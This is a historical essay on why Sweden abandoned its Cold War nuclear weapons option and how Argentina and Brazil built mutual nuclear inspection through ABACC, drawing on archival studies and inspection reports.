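Heavy water was the weak point of the plan. Atomenergi expected to import it from Norway, preferably without foreign inspection, but Norway could not guarantee enough. Sweden hoped to build its own heavy water plant at Ljungaverk, in the north, but never did. Atomenergi completed a reactor at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, which used Norwegian and American heavy water for civilian purposes only. It built a second at Marviken, near Norrköping, but never put it into production.

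FOA's scientists designed a program to produce 100 tactical nuclear weapons, relatively small ones for use against an invading force. If each had contained 6 kilograms of plutonium, like the Nagasaki bomb, Sweden would have needed about 600 kilograms. Taiwan's 40-megawatt research reactor, running continuously, would have taken about 41 years to make that much. Even if the Swedish designs needed less, an arsenal of this size required reactors as large as those in power stations, so the weapons plan depended on the power program going as Atomenergi intended.

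### How close Sweden came

In 1955 FOA concluded that Sweden could build a nuclear weapon if it had the plutonium. By 1958 its scientists were confident enough for politicians to make a decision. Work on materials was much further behind. When Sweden signed the NPT ten years later, it still had no reprocessing plant and no secure supply of heavy water. The air force planned to drop the bombs from two Swedish fighters, the Saab Lansen and the Saab Draken, but both aircraft would have needed further technical work.

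Jonter (2010) concludes in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that by 1968 Sweden's program could have produced weapons "within a few years". Wohlstetter's later estimate of one year looks short for a country that had never built a reprocessing plant. Sweden got further with weapon design than South Korea ever did, but neither country had a reprocessing plant.

### Erlander's postponement

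The public debate began in 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a report in favour of nuclear weapons. He wanted them mainly for use against an invasion, though they might also deter one. The Conservative Party agreed. The Liberals were mildly sympathetic, the Centre Party had no position, and the governing Social Democrats were divided.

Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first wanted Sweden to have the bomb. He had studied physics and discussed nuclear research with scientists such as Niels Bohr. The strongest opposition came from the Federation of Social Democratic Women and its leader, Inga Thorsson, who also sat on the party's board. When the board met in February 1956, Erlander asked both sides to wait until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about producing the weapons, and that a Swedish decision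 could complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The board agreed, and Thorsson and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, left the meeting in protest.

When the question returned in 1958, FOA prepared two research plans: a "device program" to design a nuclear weapon and a "protection program" to study how to defend Sweden against a nuclear attack. In July the Riksdag gave FOA more money for protection research. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed with the government that there was still too little technical knowledge for a final decision, and even the Conservative leader, Jarl Hjalmarsson, did not ask for one yet.

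Erlander then appointed a party committee with members from both sides. Its secretary was Olof Palme, who later succeeded Erlander as prime minister. Palme found a compromise by proposing wider protection research, and in December 1959 the committee recommended putting off the decision until at least the mid-1960s. It also barred FOA from research aimed directly at making nuclear weapons.

In practice FOA went on studying weapons design and calculating what production would cost. Anyone planning a defence against nuclear weapons needs to know how they work, so the line between protection research and weapons design was never clear. But Jonter concludes that protection research served as a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if its policy changed. The government called its policy "freedom of action". Opponents of a Swedish bomb could accept it because Sweden was not building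 one, and supporters could accept it because the research continued. It was a form of hedging, though Erlander adopted it at least as much to hold his party together as to prepare for a worse threat.

### Whether the opponents changed the outcome

The campaign against the bomb grew during the delay. Thorsson organised local meetings, and in 1958 a petition by 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders became the basis of the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The network barred communists from prominent roles so that nobody could dismiss it as a Soviet front. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies joined the opposition. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959.

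In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 percent and opposition had risen to 69 percent. Jonter (2020), in *スウェーデンと原爆*, a Japanese-language paper on the Swedish reversal, reports a similar result for 1967, with 19 percent in favour and 73 percent against.

Public opinion may have influenced Erlander's change of mind less than these polls suggest. In December 1957, when opinion was still almost evenly divided, Erlander told the foreign minister, Östen Undén, that he had come to oppose tactical nuclear weapons almost completely, according to Undén's diary. Undén had long opposed the bomb, partly because he thought it might provoke the Soviet Union into a preventive nuclear attack. Erlander later wrote that he had needed years of reading and discussion to reach a position.

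The split in the party came earlier and probably mattered more. Without Thorsson and her allies, Erlander would have had much less reason to ask for a delay in 1956, when he still favoured the bomb. Public opposition then made it politically risky for any later leader to revive the plan. Erlander helped the opponents by keeping his view private and encouraging an open debate, so they could campaign without appearing to attack him.

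The slow technical work also helped them. If Atomenergi had been ready to supply plutonium in 1956, Erlander could not have said that the decision was premature. Jonter traces the delay to the choice to combine the weapons plan with a self-sufficient power program, which had looked like a great advantage around 1950. Sweden's domestic politics differed from those Sagan found in India, where a few scientists and officials could settle the matter in private.

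### Money, aircraft and the generals' doubts

Swedish commanders also became less united about nuclear weapons. The army and navy expected most of the money for the weapons to go to the air force, leaving less for them. The air force had doubts too, because it was paying for a new fighter aircraft that the government might cut back or cancel if it also bought nuclear weapons.

Meanwhile, the Kennedy administration moved away from massive retaliation, the threat to answer an attack immediately with large-scale nuclear destruction. According to Jonter, this led Swedish planners to reconsider how useful nuclear weapons would be. By 1965 Sweden's commander-in-chief was calling the decision a political matter and asking only for research money.

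The military did not give up quickly. After the 1963 treaty banned all but underground nuclear tests, Swedish commanders argued that underground testing would let the Soviet Union perfect small weapons suitable for threatening a country like Sweden. The National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?*, which draws on State Department intelligence reports from the 1960s, describes how Swedlund's successor, Torsten Rapp, kept seeking money for weapons research in the mid-1960s. Erlander had privately decided against the bomb by then and kept delaying the decision on funds. Cost therefore seems to have divided the bomb's supporters and weakened their case, but not to have persuaded the high command on its own to abandon the option.

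### Cheap American fuel

At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of its enriched uranium. This made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched fuel, much cheaper to run. American officials had two non-proliferation reasons for the price cut. Weapons-grade material is harder to obtain from the used fuel of a light-water reactor than from that of a heavy-water reactor, and buyers of American enriched uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons.

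By the mid-1960s Sweden had turned from heavy-water to light-water reactors. Swedish power companies and officials saw that the heavy-water program was becoming an expensive way to produce electricity. A light-water reactor would spare them the cost of developing their own fuel supply, and American suppliers could offer it as more reliable. Cheap enriched uranium could even fuel the heavy-water reactors at Ågesta and Marviken, but Sweden could not then use their plutonium in a bomb.

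This is Sweden's clearest case of a civil reward. Unlike South Korea in 1975, Sweden did not have to renounce anything to receive it. The condition applied only to the uranium, so in principle Sweden could have kept a separate heavy-water reactor for weapons. But FOA had expected the power program to provide the reactors and much of the expertise. Once the power industry no longer wanted heavy water, the armed forces would have had to pay for a separate plutonium program when they were already arguing over money for aircraft.

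The inducement worked well because it changed what made commercial sense for Sweden's power industry, so nobody had to persuade Swedlund or Rapp that Sweden did not need a bomb. The price cut's effect also depended on supply denial. Sweden had to promise to use American fuel peacefully, and Swedish planners had already ruled out importing uranium for weapons. Cheap, plentiful uranium without conditions would have helped FOA as well as the power companies.

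### American arms and American disapproval

American officials opposed a Swedish bomb because they feared that if a peaceful, democratic country acquired nuclear weapons, others would be more likely to follow. They also thought a bomb program would take money from Sweden's conventional forces, which the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)* described as by far the most effective in Scandinavia. The council judged that without outside help, particularly weapons designs and Western equipment, a Swedish program would be "costly and lengthy".

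NSC 6006/1, an American policy paper from 1960, allowed officials to sell Sweden modern weapons or license Swedish companies to make them, as long as NATO allies had the first chance to buy. Officials were not to supply nuclear warheads, and were to discourage Sweden from producing its own. Sweden had already bought 2,000 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles and was asking about several other types.

These sales made Sweden's conventional forces stronger and more dependent on the United States. Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Sammanfattning av betänkandet ”Fred och säkerhet”* (2002), the summary of an official Swedish inquiry into security policy, describes an exchange of military technology that grew from 1962 onward to cover submarine designs, torpedoes and combat aircraft. The exchange gave Sweden advanced technology at fairly low cost. In return, the United States gained an effective veto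 over Swedish exports of any military product containing American technology, including the Viggen fighter.

According to Jonter, American officials told Sweden, mostly through informal channels, what it could do if it wanted this cooperation to continue. This was much milder than Washington's later explicit threats to South Korea. The United States also had reason not to carry out a threat, because it wanted a strong Sweden beside Norway and Denmark. During the Vietnam War, an American defence secretary cancelled a Swedish order for Redeye anti-aircraft missiles, fearing that some might reach Vietnamese hands, but Washington completed the sale in early 1970. The inquiry found that the United States otherwise continued military cooperation despite its anger at Swedish criticism of the war.

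American disapproval therefore made building a bomb riskier for Sweden, and Swedish officers had more to lose from that disapproval each year. But Jonter notes that the United States could not simply have stopped a determined Swedish government. American influence was greatest over the armed forces and industry, which needed American technology, and it reinforced doubts that Erlander already had.

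### Disarmament as a way out

In 1961 Erlander told Undén that acquiring nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Undén, who was becoming more ambitious about disarmament, asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, to develop a Swedish policy on it. In October he proposed to the United Nations that states without nuclear weapons form a "non-nuclear club", whose members would promise not to make or acquire them. The General Assembly adopted a resolution based on his plan in December, though the United States and many of its allies disliked it.

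In February 1962 the Swedish government said it was ready to give up its nuclear option and join a nuclear-free zone in Europe, as large as possible, if the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing. A month later it accepted an American invitation to join the new Eighteen Nations Disarmament Committee in Geneva. Jonter reports that the Americans wanted Sweden included because they believed it was more likely to abandon the bomb if it took part in the talks and could hope for results. A seat at the talks was easy to grant, and it appealed to the same wish for international standing that leads some countries to seek nuclear weapons.

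*Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) describes disarmament work as "an exit" from the weapons plans. It allowed supporters and opponents of a Swedish bomb to agree on a new role for the country without either side admitting defeat. After 1968 the Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives all supported disarmament work.

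However, the non-proliferation norm cannot have started the change. When Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, the IAEA was new and the NPT was more than ten years away. Jan Prawitz, a longtime member of the inner circle of Swedish disarmament policy, told the magazine Framsyn (2004) that as late as 1965 Sweden put its own freedom of action ahead of a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology.

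By 1968 Sweden had much less reason to preserve its freedom of action. The public was against a bomb, the commanders were divided, and the power industry was turning to light-water reactors. In the NPT talks Sweden had pushed for a package that would also ban all nuclear tests and end the production of material for weapons. It got only a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but still signed the treaty on 19 August. By signing, Sweden gave up an option it had largely stopped preparing to use. It ratified the treaty in 1970, and the remaining weapons research ended by 1972. Jonter later surveyed FOA's archives for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, which wanted to show the IAEA that all such work had stopped.

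### What NSC 6006/1 promised

American records opened after the Cold War suggested another explanation, that Sweden gave up the bomb because the United States had secretly agreed to protect it. The main evidence is a paragraph of NSC 6006/1. An early draft said that the United States should be prepared to come to Sweden's defence, if possible together with NATO countries. At a meeting on 1 April 1960, Secretary of State Christian Herter asked how Washington could do this without first telling Sweden and its own allies, and complained that Sweden would gain a great deal and give nothing in return. President Eisenhower had the paragraph removed for further study and approved a more careful version on 10 November.

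| Situation | What American officials were to do |
|---|---|
| General war, with Sweden neutral | Try to prevent Sweden from helping the Soviet bloc |
| General war, with a Soviet bloc attack on Sweden | Encourage and help Sweden to resist, without prejudice to American commitments to NATO |
| Soviet bloc attack on Sweden alone | Be prepared to help as part of a NATO or UN response |
| Communist control of Finland | Consider promoting Swedish membership of NATO |

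The National Security Council added that the sentence about an attack on Sweden alone was a basis only for American planning, not for NATO planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to say that the United States would act by itself if necessary, but Eisenhower chose the weaker wording. The paragraph does not mention using nuclear weapons on Sweden's behalf, or make American help depend on Sweden giving up its own.

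President Kennedy rescinded the paper in May 1962, but the policy continued. In 2002 the official inquiry, led by the diplomat Rolf Ekéus, reported finding a 1962 American guideline paper on Sweden. The inquiry called the policy a "security guarantee" and concluded that it remained in force under Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, and probably under Ford, Carter and later presidents. The United States had decided on it alone, without a basis in NATO. *Fred och säkerhet* (Utrikesdepartementet 2002), the Swedish foreign ministry's announcement of the findings, adds that Swedish officials did not know of the guideline paper. Jonter likewise found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about the intention it had adopted in 1960.

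"Guarantee" is therefore too strong a word, at least in the usual sense of a promise to another state. A promise that nobody has communicated cannot reassure the country it protects or deter an attacker, and Sweden cannot have traded its nuclear option for a promise it did not know about. American officials had policies both to help defend Sweden and to discourage a Swedish bomb, but they did not offer one in exchange for the other.

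### What Swedish officers believed

Swedish officers may still have guessed correctly that the United States would protect Sweden. From the late 1950s the American military became much more open with Swedish attachés in Washington, and senior officers from each country regularly visited the other. Jonter argues that the Swedish high command took this change to mean that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. He reports that most Swedish military planning after 1960 assumed American help against a Soviet attack. He thinks this expectation made it easier for the commanders, and then the Conservatives, to drop their demand for a bomb.

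The Ekéus inquiry examined military planning for 1969 to 1989 and found no evidence that Sweden had prepared in peacetime to fight alongside NATO, which would have undermined its neutrality. This is compatible with Jonter's claim, since officers can expect help without arranging for it. *Svensk utrikes- och säkerhetspolitik* (2002), a chapter of the inquiry's report, explains that Soviet planners also had to expect that Sweden would turn to the United States if attacked. Swedish planners thought an isolated Soviet attack implausible and expected any attack to come during a wider European war, when Moscow could spare only a small part of its forces for Sweden. Strong conventional forces might be enough to deter or defeat an attack of that size.

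The belief in American help probably did not change minds by itself. In 1949 Swedlund had served on a Scandinavian defence committee which concluded that the region would need Western help from the first stage of a war. Five years later he called for nuclear weapons anyway, though he may have been less confident than his successors that the help would come. Rapp was still asking for research money in the mid-1960s, several years after the supposed change in American attitudes. Erlander had turned against the bomb almost three years before Eisenhower approved the paragraph on defending Sweden.

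### Cole's explanation and Jonter's

*Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole, 1994), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives more weight to strategic thinking. Cole suggests that the best way to keep a country from building nuclear weapons may be to make its defence specialists better nuclear strategists, because people who study how they would use the weapons may find that the weapons create more problems than they solve. Cole also describes Sweden as relying on the "most astonishing logic" that the NATO umbrella somehow protected it.

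Jonter accepts that many officers believed in this umbrella, but gives more weight to politics and technology. In his account, the plan to make power and plutonium together was slow and left Sweden dependent on American help. The delay gave opponents time to organise, and Erlander managed the dispute skilfully. At a talk announced in the Wilson Center's *Explaining Nuclear Forbearance*, Jonter criticised earlier general explanations of the Swedish case for relying too heavily on published English-language works, though he did not name Cole. Historians had few primary sources until Sweden declassified much of the record.

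Cole's account helps explain why the military eventually stopped pressing for the bomb, since officers who studied nuclear war in detail found reasons to prefer other weapons. Jonter's account better explains the years from 1956 to 1960, when politicians put off the decision while Swedlund was still demanding a bomb. It also has stronger evidence, including diaries and government files from the time. But Jonter lists many causes, and it is hard to know which were necessary for Sweden to give up the weapons option. Party opposition and slow technical work look the most important, because both were already factors in 1956. American fuel prices then removed the industrial basis for the weapons plan.

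Relations between the blocs improved in the late 1960s, but the Ekéus inquiry treats the Soviet Union as the one great threat to Sweden until 1989. The end of the Soviet threat was therefore not among the reasons Sweden gave up its nuclear option.

### Sweden in NATO

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Brodén and colleagues point out that joining meant accepting the alliance's policy of extended nuclear deterrence. Before Sweden applied for membership, Persbo (2021) noted in *Weapons of Mass Debate* that its government already tended to see nuclear deterrence as good for European stability, though it still wanted a world without nuclear weapons. An open treaty promise has now replaced the unannounced intention of 1960, although the treaty does not oblige any ally to use nuclear weapons.

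In the autumn of 2025, the *Daily Mail* and other outlets reported that some Swedish political leaders wanted to restart a national nuclear weapons program. General Michael Claesson, the head of the armed forces, denied that any such plan existed. He said that Sweden was part of NATO's deterrence system and needed no further nuclear arrangement (Allen 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). Swedish officers in the 1960s may have reasoned similarly, but they had no treaty to rely on.

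Claesson's argument depends on the promise remaining believable. Brodén and colleagues wrote earlier in 2025 that European leaders were reconsidering how much they could rely on American security guarantees. That makes British and French nuclear forces more important to countries such as Sweden. Britain commits its weapons to NATO's defence, but France stays out of the alliance's nuclear planning, so French protection would need a separate understanding. In February 2020, President Emmanuel Macron invited European partners to discuss the role of French nuclear forces. Protection from either country would be easier to reconcile with the NPT than a Swedish bomb. To build one, Sweden would have to leave or break the treaty and construct the reprocessing or enrichment plant it never had during the Cold War.

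## Argentina and Brazil, 1979–1998, two rivals who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of building nuclear weapons without an ally promising to protect them or threatening to withdraw its protection. Both belonged to a regional defence pact with the United States, but when Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands (Malvinas) in 1982, Washington supported Britain. Each government watched the other more closely than any other rival. Between 1979 and 1998 they settled a dispute over a river, showed each other their secret enrichment plants, and set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

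### Plants outside safeguards

Neither country would join the NPT, which both considered unfair because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Both had helped negotiate the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, but neither let it take full effect on its own territory until 1994. They also claimed the right to carry out "peaceful nuclear explosions", for example to dig canals, with devices that work in the same way as bombs.

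Argentina was ahead of Brazil for most of this period. Its first power reactor, Atucha I, was running on natural uranium by 1974. In November 1983, weeks before handing power to an elected president, the military government announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a secret plant in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly more easily. Argentina was also building a pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

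Brazil first tried to buy a complete nuclear industry from West Germany, agreeing in 1975 on eight power reactors and on enrichment and reprocessing technology, all under IAEA safeguards. The German enrichment method was experimental and never became competitive. American officials had blocked the sale of German centrifuges and withdrawn fuel guarantees for Brazil's first power reactor. These moves helped persuade Brazilian commanders to develop enrichment at home. From the late 1970s the armed forces ran a "parallel" program outside safeguards. The navy built centrifuges, officially to fuel a submarine, while the army planned a graphite reactor that could make plutonium and the air force experimented with lasers. Only the navy's project succeeded, and by the end of the 1980s it had enriched uranium to 20 percent, the limit now set in South Korea's agreement with the United States.

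### Weapons intent and the Cachimbo shaft

*Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle, 1999) summarises a workshop of former officials and scholars from both countries and the United States. The workshop found little evidence that either government ever decided to build nuclear weapons, and none that Argentina had worked on a weapon itself.

The evidence about Brazil is more incriminating. President Ernesto Geisel, the general who signed the German agreement, reportedly told his National Security Council that Brazil did not intend to build weapons but should leave the option open. A secret council document of November 1984 listed nuclear explosives among the aims of the parallel program. General Danilo Venturini, who signed the document, said in 1995 that the explosives could have been used for engineering work such as opening a channel. José Goldemberg, a physicist who later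 oversaw the nuclear program as a minister, believed that the air force would have designed the device.

In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported deep holes at an air force site in the Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. Work on submarine fuel would not obviously require a test shaft. But Brazil had no known stock of material for a bomb, and a later inquiry found no significant weapons work at any military laboratory. The holes suggest that some officers wanted to be ready to test a device, but not that the government had decided to build one. Sagan's idea of nuclear ambivalence fits Brazil well, because each armed service had its own project and its own reasons for pursuing it.

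Each country's program also gave the other a reason to continue. A 1981 Brazilian study warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. The following year, Brazilian intelligence officers in Buenos Aires described Argentina as the developing world's strongest candidate to become a nuclear power, but concluded that it was not then building a bomb.

### The river settlement and the 1980 agreement

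In the 1970s the two countries quarrelled mainly over water. Brazil and Paraguay planned a huge dam at Itaipu on the Paraná River, and Argentina feared that it would ruin Argentina's own planned dam downstream at Corpus. In 1974 Jorge Cosentino, the director of Atucha I, showed a Brazilian military delegation around the plant and invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn whatever they wished. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a study based on archives in both countries and Germany, Brazil's foreign minister saw benefits in cooperation, but Geisel wrote on the memorandum that it would have to wait until the two countries had resolved their disputes, including Itaipu.

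Foreigners were already suggesting joint inspection. In 1974 West German diplomats proposed a regional agency called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. The Argentine foreign ministry liked Findley's plan, partly because it might ease a dispute with Canada over safeguards. Brazil dismissed it as one individual's idea, and the Carter administration was not interested.

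In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels and limits for both dams. Seven months later Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires, where the two governments, both still military dictatorships, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. It covered joint research on power reactors, exchanges of nuclear materials, uranium prospecting and fuel manufacture. It did not mention inspections, and neither side renounced nuclear explosives.

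The Falklands war brought Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil took over Argentina's consular work in Britain, helped the Argentine navy with logistics and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. Afterwards both countries' armed forces paid more attention to threats from outside South America. But in October 1985 a Brazilian air force plane left its route to Chile and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice, so *"A verification cotton" between crystals* is too strong when it describes the prospect of war between the two countries as having vanished.

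### Presidents visit the secret plants

The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* covers the next six years using declassified papers. In May 1985 the government of Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's first elected president after the dictatorship, proposed that the two countries inspect each other's plants and give up peaceful nuclear explosions. Brazil had just returned to civilian rule under José Sarney. The Brazilian foreign minister was receptive, but a few months later the press quoted the army minister as favouring a Brazilian bomb, and the Argentine ambassador asked for an explanation.

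Sarney met Alfonsín at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985 and accepted only a joint working group. He probably hesitated more because of the Brazilian armed forces, which still had great influence, than because he distrusted Argentina. Alfonsín then tried to build confidence by inviting Sarney to see the plant that worried Brazil most.

| Date | What one country showed or told the other |
|---|---|
| November 1983 | Argentina informs Brazil of its enrichment work before announcing it |
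| December 1986 | Brazil admits Argentine officials to a secret navy enrichment laboratory in São Paulo |
| July 1987 | Alfonsín takes Sarney to Pilcaniyeu |
| September 1987 | Sarney sends an envoy to tell Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment success before the public announcement |
| April 1988 | Sarney receives Alfonsín at the navy's centrifuge plant at Aramar |
| November 1988 | Brazilian officials visit the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza |

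The presidents' visits were useful because each government revealed its secrets to its rival first, before it had any agreement to rely on. A president touring a plant cannot tell whether someone has diverted uranium, but the visits made it harder for military officers in either country to claim that the other was hiding a bomb program. At Aramar the presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee that met every 120 days, so technicians and diplomats stayed in contact between summits.

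### From visits to a joint agency

Opposition candidates won the next presidential elections in both countries, and officials feared the new governments would drop the policy. Instead, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor de Mello in Brazil took it further. In September 1990 Collor went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime into the shaft. He then told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. On 28 November the two presidents announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material, talks with the IAEA and steps to bring the Tlatelolco treaty into force.

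The experts drafting the system had assumed that each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other's plants. But if Argentine officials then found uranium missing in Brazil, one government would be accusing the other. The presidents surprised some of the drafters by deciding to create a separate organisation to handle such findings. The organisation, which a Brazilian naval safeguards expert compared to cotton packed between two crystals, would also stand between the two countries and the IAEA, whose inspectors the Brazilian navy suspected of industrial espionage.

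Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. They promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and renounced all nuclear explosives, even peaceful ones, because there was no technical way to tell those from weapons. Marzo (2025), the agency's Brazilian secretary, takes both congresses' approval of the agreement within five months as a sign of strong political support.

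On 13 December 1991, a day after their bilateral agreement took effect, the two governments and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA. It placed all nuclear material in both countries under international safeguards and entered into force in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. Joining mainly ended their long political refusal to accept the treaty, and it added little inspection because the IAEA already had the access the treaty requires.

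### How an ABACC inspection works

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check plants in each other's countries. Each government nominates its own inspectors, and ABACC's commission, which has two members from each country, appoints them. Most inspectors have ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and work for ABACC only during a mission. A permanent secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians plans the inspections and evaluates the results. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, puts the budget at about $5 million a year, which the countries share equally.

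Inspection starts with each country's declarations. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, describes three regular reports that each country sends on every accounting area. One records material entering and leaving, usually each month. Another lists everything physically present on a given date, and the third compares the two over a longer period, usually a year. If a plant should hold 1,050 kilograms of uranium according to its records and the operators find 1,048, the missing 2 kilograms count as "material unaccounted for". Small gaps are normal because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors look for a gap that is too large for these explanations or that keeps growing.

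At the plant, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports, count containers and fuel assemblies, and measure some of them with radiation detectors. They also take samples for laboratories in the two countries to analyse, and a sample from Brazil may go to a laboratory in Argentina or vice versa. They put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them between visits, and install cameras to record movements of material. If the results do not explain a serious discrepancy, ABACC can order a special inspection with access to more places and information.

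ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures:

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| of which enrichment plants | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| of which power reactors, including one under construction in each country | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Inspections to check a full inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
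| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Days of inspection work, counted per inspector | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Argentina has twice as many facilities as Brazil, but more than half of them are small laboratories, stores and similar sites. Brazil took up more of the inspectors' time in 2024, partly because ABACC kept inspectors at the Angra 2 power reactor almost continuously from April to September while workers moved used fuel into dry storage. ABACC used 55 of its 100 available inspectors. They made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and applied 1,265 seals.

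All this covered 4,655 significant quantities of nuclear material, much of it probably plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. The amount grew to 4,780 in 2025, when ABACC carried out 119 inspections with a pool of 98 inspectors.

The IAEA inspects the same plants as ABACC, usually at the same time. Joint inspections spare operators from being inspected twice, and ABACC's inspectors coordinate the work on site. The two agencies share cameras, seals and instruments. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Each agency must still reach its own conclusion, and the IAEA makes independent measurements. The IAEA would be the one to report a violation to the UN Security Council. Marzo recalled that it took about three years to persuade sceptical IAEA staff that ABACC could do serious technical work.

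### Checking centrifuges without seeing them

Brazil's centrifuges are difficult to inspect because the navy designed them and regards the design as a military and commercial secret. An inspector who could study the machines might also learn how to build them, which would spread the technology. Inspectors therefore use "managed access", which lets them check how a plant is being used while its owner hides sensitive parts.

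Inspectors mostly need to know what enters and leaves the centrifuges. For example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. Suppose the operator reports turning this into 111 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent and 889 kilograms of leftover uranium at 0.3 percent. The fuel then contains about 4.4 kilograms of uranium-235 and the leftovers about 2.7, which adds up to the original 7.1. Inspectors can check these figures by weighing and sampling the containers, without seeing the centrifuges.

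Even when a plant's uranium accounts balance, someone could have brought in undeclared uranium or reconnected the machines to enrich uranium further. Inspectors therefore wipe surfaces in the plant and send the wipes to a laboratory, where tiny uranium particles can show that the plant has exceeded its declared enrichment level. ABACC collected 56 such samples in 2024. Unannounced visits leave an operator little time to hide a changed layout.

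In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over how much inspectors had to see at Brazil's new commercial plant in Resende. Brazil kept the centrifuges behind panels, and the IAEA asked for a fuller view. Late that year they compromised, and inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and equipment while the centrifuges stayed hidden. More recently, ABACC developed a way to collect uranium gas on small alumina pellets, which is faster and less intrusive than older sampling methods. Its inspectors first used it in a routine inspection in 2024. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, and the navy's technology centre helped run the course (ABACC, 2025).

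### Why the rivalry ended

Democracy is the most common explanation for the reconciliation, and it fits the later years best. Elected presidents had less reason to support military prestige projects. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes and required congressional approval. Pressure from the congress also led President Sarney to bring the military program under a reorganised civilian commission. But military governments had signed the agreements of 1979 and 1980, and Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president after military rule, rejected formal inspections in 1985. Democracy probably sped up a reconciliation that had already begun.

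Debt and economic policy help explain why Menem and Collor went further than their predecessors. Both wanted foreign investment, lower trade barriers and smaller state budgets, and a secret fuel program cost money and kept foreign technology out of reach. The United States had refused to supply Brazil with powerful computers that its state oil company and space institute needed. From late 1988 American officials offered both countries such computers, satellite technology and nuclear safety equipment in return for further commitments. When members of the US Congress resisted one computer sale to Brazil in 1990, Collor's government sent two ministers, including Goldemberg, to reassure them, and the sale went ahead. Trade between Argentina and Brazil rose from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998, but much of this growth must have come from the common market they were building.

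Dunlap emphasises the exchanges between engineers, which began in the mid-1970s and later spread to political leaders. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director at ABACC, gave him a similar account of how trust developed. This explanation is incomplete, because Geisel's note on the 1974 memorandum shows that the engineers were willing to cooperate years before the president let them. Their contacts mattered more once the politicians had agreed, because people who already knew each other could draft a detailed system in about a year.

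Argentina and Brazil opposed the NPT together so that neither would face pressure alone, and both resented the nuclear suppliers' restrictions. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat, later recalled the two countries sitting together "on the defendants' bench". Alfonsín's government wanted mutual inspection partly to convince the world of its peaceful aims without joining the treaty. The restrictions therefore gave the two rivals a reason to cooperate, which the suppliers had not planned.

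It also had the intended effect on some projects. According to Doyle, American diplomacy in the early and mid-1980s stopped several countries from selling key parts for the Ezeiza reprocessing plant, which Argentina never completed. By the late 1980s West Germany, France and Britain were joining the United States and Canada in demanding IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear plants. These restrictions raised costs and delayed work in Argentina and Brazil. Many workshop participants still thought that the United States had been too heavy-handed and had little direct influence. Former Argentine and Brazilian officials had an obvious reason to credit their own governments. The American hosts also had a stake, since one of them, Los Alamos National Laboratory, had trained some of the safeguards experts participants praised.

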